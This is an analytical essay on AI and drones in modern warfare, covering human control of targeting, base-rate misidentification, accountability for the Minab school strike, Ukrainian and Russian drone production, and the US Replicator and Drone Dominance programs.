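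The shortage of pilots may matter most in the end. According to Euromaidan Press, people struggle to fly more than five drones at once, while AI could control hundreds. *Pentagon's Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment* describes a Pentagon demonstration in which one operator hit three targets with three drones simultaneously. One person can manage three drones, but if a hundred found targets over ten minutes, a single operator would have six seconds for each approval. The army would need fewer pilots, but approvals made that quickly would give the operator little real control.

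### Mistakes, blame and escalation

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues for keeping meaningful human control. It warns that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh the harm to civilians.

The danger of misidentification depends heavily on where a drone flies. Imagine software that correctly flags 95 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. The share of flagged vehicles that are really military is

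(military share × 0.95) ÷ (military share × 0.95 + civilian share × 0.05)

Near the front, where perhaps 95 percent of vehicles are military, 99.7 percent of the flagged vehicles are military. On a highway where only one vehicle in ten is military, the share falls to 68 percent, so about a third of the flagged vehicles are civilian. These figures are invented, but the effect occurs with any classifier, so a hit rate measured in the trenches can't establish that a system is safe to use on a road in the rear. Bendett raises a similar worry about wars in which civilians and combatants mix.

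Defenders of autonomy reply that people make such mistakes too, especially when they are tired and looking at a poor video feed. That is a fair reply, but only a comparison of civilian harm under the same conditions could settle whether machines do better. The published hit rates can't, because they measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether the target was the right one. The reply also doesn't answer Peter Asaro, a philosopher quoted in *Ukranian Drones*, who objects to machines selecting targets at all.

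The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the act, or the commander, who did not choose it, and pointless to blame the machine. The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for what the weapons they launch could foreseeably do, as they are with artillery. That reply depends on testing that has shown how the weapon behaves, and if a new software version arrives every few weeks, the commander may have no good basis for foreseeing what it will do.

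*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war, so small conflicts become more likely, and these can grow. One could reply that cheap defensive drones also make invasion less attractive. The paper's argument applies equally to remotely piloted drones, whose pilots sit safely away from the target, so requiring a person to approve every strike would not reduce this risk.

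### The school in Minab

Decision-support systems leave the decision with a person, so in principle they avoid most of these objections. The United States used one on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System recommended targets, and an officer either authorized a strike or passed the file up for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. Claude, Anthropic's language model, turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts.

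An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) collects press accounts in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir responds that there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

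The officials' three explanations call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who checked the recommendation against the same files would have found nothing wrong. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, people failed to do what human control requires of them. Only the third explanation implicates the software, and even then the people who trusted it are partly at fault. Palantir's denial is consistent with all three, since a program can work as designed and still pass on a false record.

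American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA marked a Yugoslav arms agency in the wrong place on the map and military databases still showed the embassy at its old address. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that an intelligence officer had questioned the target before the strike.

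What AI changes is the number of targets. Allied forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of the Iran war, according to The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines*, or one every 48 seconds. Twenty officers sharing the approvals evenly would have had 16 minutes for each, although planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

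targets × share of bad records × share of bad records that reviewers miss

If one record in a hundred is bad, 1,000 targets will include ten based on bad records. Reviewers who catch half of these errors let five through, and reviewers who see only the bad record itself let through all ten. Faster targeting therefore does more harm unless review improves at the same rate, even if the software is at least as accurate as the analysts it replaces.

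Reviewers may also catch fewer errors when a computer makes the recommendation, a tendency called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that West Point cadets, who study AI as part of their training, are less prone to this bias than the general public. But training can't give reviewers more current information, such as a newer photograph of a building. In Mittal's simulation of the ambushed squad, the leader could choose either street, but he took the wrong one because of the false video.

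By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab. The public does not know whether Maven recommended the school, how old the intelligence was, who gave the warnings or what the approving officer saw. Without those facts, nobody can say whether a slower process without AI would have spared the school. The claim that a human made the final decision doesn't settle the question either, because officers can reject a bad target only if they have the time and independent information to recognize it.

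## Production, procurement and the rivalry with China

An army needs a steady supply of drones because it loses them so fast. In January 2025, Russia and Ukraine were losing thousands of drones a month to jamming and enemy fire, according to Euromaidan Press. In his August 2024 article, Mittal also uses production to explain Ukraine's lead. He argues that Russia buys weapons too slowly and struggles to mass-produce them, while Ukraine's commercial firms work closely with its defense industry. He adds that Western allies supply Ukraine while sanctions hold Russia back.

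The article counts Ukrainian companies but gives no output figures for either country, so it can't show which side was building more drones. Russia's later production is a better test.

### Why Mittal thought Ukraine had pulled ahead

Mittal relies on a 2014 RAND study for his account of Russia's slow procurement. If a weapon takes ten years to develop, its designers have to choose the electronics early, and by the time the weapon reaches the troops, those electronics are years behind what anyone can buy in a shop. This matters more for drones and jammers than for artillery because drones and jammers use so much commercial technology.

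The RAND study, however, described a peacetime system, eight years before the full-scale invasion. Russia flew fiber-optic drones before Ukraine did, and Mittal later described another Russian invention. According to www1.ru's account of his September 2025 article, Russian crews began using a larger drone as a relay and connecting a strike drone to it with a second fiber. The two fly out together, and the strike drone's own spool unwinds only after the relay stops, which extends the strike drone's reach to 50 or 60 kilometers. An army that depended on ten-year programs would not be fielding devices like this, though the study may still be right about tanks and aircraft.

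As evidence of Ukraine's commercial ties, Mittal cites more than 200 registered drone makers and 50 electronic warfare firms, many of which made civilian products before the war. The Washington think tank CEPA also puts the number of new Ukrainian drone companies above 200, so the count looks sound, but it is a poor guide to output. CEPA reported that one firm, TAF Drones, was making 40,000 drones a month when Ukraine's goal was a million FPV drones in a year. At that rate, TAF could have supplied nearly half the total.

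The United States has more drone companies than Mittal counted in Ukraine but makes far fewer drones. DroneXL (2026), drawing on a *Forbes* column by the founder of an American defense company, put the American industry at roughly 500 firms that together made under 100,000 drones a year, an average of fewer than 200 per firm. Ukraine was making 2 million FPV drones a year. The founder stands to benefit if American production looks weak, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

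Ukraine urgently needed drones, and its government was ready to pay for them, with $2 billion for production in the year CEPA describes. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, adds that Ukraine's leaders thought drones could make up for Russia's superior artillery and their own shortage of soldiers. Close ties with commercial firms probably helped those firms learn what the front needed, but they would have had little to build without the orders.

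Later events have contradicted Mittal's claim about mass production more than any of his others. He credited Russia with deep expertise but said it had historically struggled to produce at scale, since many of its factories made older systems for export and only some of its units received modern equipment. Yet Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. In *Move Fast and Scale*, their account of an American drone program, former Pentagon officials Hicks and Sherman write that by 2026 Russia, Ukraine and Iran were all routinely making tens of thousands of cheap drones a month.

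Ma cites the Institute for the Study of War's view that Russia now favors mass production of a few models over innovation. Mittal described a Russia that did almost the opposite. The drawback of mass production is that an enemy who faces the same few models every night learns how to stop them, as Ukraine has largely done with the Shahed.

Mittal acknowledged that Russia still obtained critical goods from China and Iran, but thought that sanctions left it short in many key areas. For small drones, however, China is the most important supplier to both armies. The Moscow Times (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that China had stopped selling drones to Ukraine and its allies but still sold them to Russia. Despite this, Ukrainians could still buy spools of fiber on the Chinese shopping site AliExpress. But the cutoff worried Ukraine enough that it developed its own spool, the Silkworm.

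Sanctions did not stop Russia from becoming a mass producer, but its growth doesn't prove that they failed, because it might have built even more without them. Ukraine's supply of parts was also less secure than Mittal's contrast between the two countries implied.

### Can factories win a war?

Mittal concludes that armies now win wars "as much in labs and factories" as in combat. The claim is hard to refute in this general form, because every winning army has had both weapons and soldiers. A testable version would predict that a side that builds more and better weapons for a year or two will then gain ground, or at least stop losing it.

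Afghanistan counts against even that version, because the United States outproduced the Taliban in every kind of weapon for twenty years and lost. Mittal's own article gives another exception when it says that giving advanced equipment to a few select units worked well for Russia in its 2014 campaign. That campaign ended before any country's factories could respond. His lesson therefore fits long wars of attrition between industrial states, and he does say that Russia's approach works less well along a 600-mile front.

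In such a war, the strongest evidence against Mittal's claim would be a side that led in production and technology but kept retreating because it lacked soldiers or because its enemy trained and organized drone crews better. Russia's Rubicon units suggest that organization matters a good deal. But Ukraine's retreats don't clearly test the claim, because Russia kept its advantage in artillery, and a proper test has to count shell factories as well as drone factories.

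### Replicator

Ukraine expanded drone production while under attack, whereas the United States tried to do so in peacetime through the Replicator program. A search found nothing by Mittal on Replicator, American drone output or China's drones. In the August 2024 article, China appears only as one of Russia's suppliers, and "swarms" refers only to Ukraine's drones over Kursk.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous air, land and sea systems by August 2025 to counter China, which has more ships, missiles and troops in the region. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that spreading firepower across many cheap machines makes it harder to destroy and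 forces the enemy to use interceptors that cost more than their targets. Russia gains the same cost advantage when Ukraine has to fire a Patriot missile at a Shahed drone.

Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, describe Replicator mainly as an attempt to change how the Pentagon buys things. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and one of the armed services each confirm in turn that a weapon meets a need, and selection can take one to two years. Replicator put all three on the same secure call, and Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement. Deliveries began in May 2024. The armed services ran the purchases, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, coordinated them.

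The funding was modest, at about $1 billion over two years. Hicks once put this at about 0.5 percent of the defense budget, but $500 million a year is closer to 0.06 percent. The money also had to come through the ordinary budget process. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed one for 2025, leaving the Pentagon on a stopgap that largely froze spending at existing levels.

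Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, set up Replicator's second phase in September 2024 to protect bases and troops from small drones. His successor, Pete Hegseth, moved the phase's resources to a new joint task force in August 2025, and the Pentagon announced the first purchase in January 2026, more than fifteen months after Austin's order.

### Hundreds or thousands

Replicator's first phase seems to have fallen far short of its target. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. The Washington Times (2025) and Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* cite that finding.

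These reports appear to rest largely on one remark by T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator's first phase at DIU. At a Brookings Institution event in August 2025, Allen said that the team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). But Allen had left in June, two months before the deadline, so the remark doesn't cover the last deliveries. The Pentagon has kept the exact target and total secret.

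Hicks and Sherman say the program was on track when they left office in January 2025. They concede that they don't know whether it met the goal by August or, if it fell short, why. They also quote Hegseth's testimony that it had made "enormous strides toward" fielding thousands, which could be true even if it had fielded only hundreds.

Responsible Statecraft, which opposes much American military spending, relays a harsher account from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity. A few were unfinished or existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones, which it would need for a real swarm. Asia Times, citing the same newspaper, says the missed deadline forced the Pentagon to move Replicator to a new unit,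 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Some of The Washington Times' sources say the Pentagon had always planned to move it out of DIU.

Hicks and Sherman mention the *Journal*'s report of delays but don't discuss its complaints about the weapons. Those complaints deserve an answer because Allen's remark lends them some support. If thousands of drones were on contract and only hundreds had arrived, much of the delay came after the Pentagon had agreed to buy them. Late budgets could still have contributed by delaying the contracts. A former official told The Washington Times that the new administration had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority", which could explain slow orders in 2025 but not unfinished designs in 2023.

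Price alone does not explain the shortfall. One of the chosen weapons, the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, costs well over $100,000. At $150,000 each, 3,000 would have cost $450 million, less than half of Replicator's budget. Responsible Statecraft contrasts the Switchblade with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300, but the cheapest FPV drones have a shorter range and a smaller warhead.

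Replicator also complicates Mittal's view of commercial firms. Three-quarters of the companies that won contracts were from outside the traditional defense industry, and he credits this kind of connection between the military and commercial firms for Ukraine's success. Yet some of The Washington Times' sources blame the delays on DIU's preference for newcomers, some of which had only prototypes. Commercial firms can bring new technology to an army quickly, but they need a finished design and a production line to deliver thousands of drones.

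### The push for cheap attack drones

The Pentagon's newer Drone Dominance Program has the simpler aim of buying small one-way attack drones in bulk. Companies compete in four rounds, called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones and score them. The Pentagon invited 25 companies to the first round, at Fort Benning in February 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to spend about $150 million on 30,000 drones afterward, or about $5,000 each.

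In June the Department of War, as the Pentagon now also calls itself, said that deliveries were under way and that it would order 60,000 more drones in September. It wants the price to fall to about $3,000 as orders grow. According to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the overall goal is more than 200,000 drones by January 2028.

The British company Skycutter won the first round with an FPV drone it developed with SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) quotes Skycutter's claim that SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month. If so, SkyFall alone could fill the American order in under two months.

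| What the figure counts | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator systems of all types, by mid-2025 | Hundreds | Delivered |
| Drone Dominance, first round | 30,000 | Ordered; deliveries under way in June 2026 |
| Drone Dominance, all rounds | More than 200,000 | Goal for January 2028 |
| Neros, an American FPV maker | 100,000 | Company's goal for the end of 2026 |
| SkyFall, Ukraine | 123,000 a month | Partner's claim |

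Neros was previously making 2,500 drones a month, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, so its goal requires a very large increase. Estimates of earlier US production also differ. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that the United States made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* (2026). That figure can't include every civilian and military drone if the industry was making close to 100,000 a year. Michael also has a political reason to make the earlier record look poor.

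The budget has grown faster than production. Roger Wicker, who championed the spending and chairs the Senate committee that oversees the military, writes in *Ending China’s drone dominance with a made-in-America revival* that the military had rarely spent more than $100 million a year on small drones before Congress provided $2.5 billion, including over $1 billion for Drone Dominance.

In July 2026 Hegseth ordered a new office to manage both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that by October he was seeking another $50 billion, fifty times Replicator's original budget. He wanted it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Michael had said in June that without such a bill the Pentagon would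 have to give up some of its most advanced traditional weapons to pay for drones, according to *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026).

That trade could leave the United States worse prepared for a war with China, because 200,000 FPV drones would be far more useful in a land war like Ukraine's. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, more than twice the range of even Russia's relayed fiber-optic drones. Troops already on Taiwan could fly FPV drones at landing craft near the beaches, but American forces farther away would need larger and more expensive drones, or the long-range missiles that the Pentagon might cut.

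### What China makes

A fair comparison with China would require knowing how many attack drones its military buys each year. Neither Hicks and Sherman nor the Congressional Research Service gives this figure. Sales by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small civilian drones, are not a substitute, because most of its customers buy drones to take photos and video.

DJI's dominance does matter for the supply of parts. Hicks and Sherman say that DJI had nearly cornered the commercial market in small drones and many of their components, so the Pentagon had to work around a supply chain that China controlled. Drone Dominance bans Chinese parts, so Skycutter and SkyFall had to redesign their drone to qualify. Neros buys all its electronics in the United States but still gets motors and antennas from allied countries. American companies therefore have to build up a supply of parts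 while expanding their factories, whereas Chinese manufacturers already have that supply.

Michael says the United States leads China in AI and is catching up on drones. Its AI lead could help with terminal guidance and with software that coordinates many drones at once. But Replicator had trouble with that kind of coordination software, and better software can't make up for a shortage of motors.
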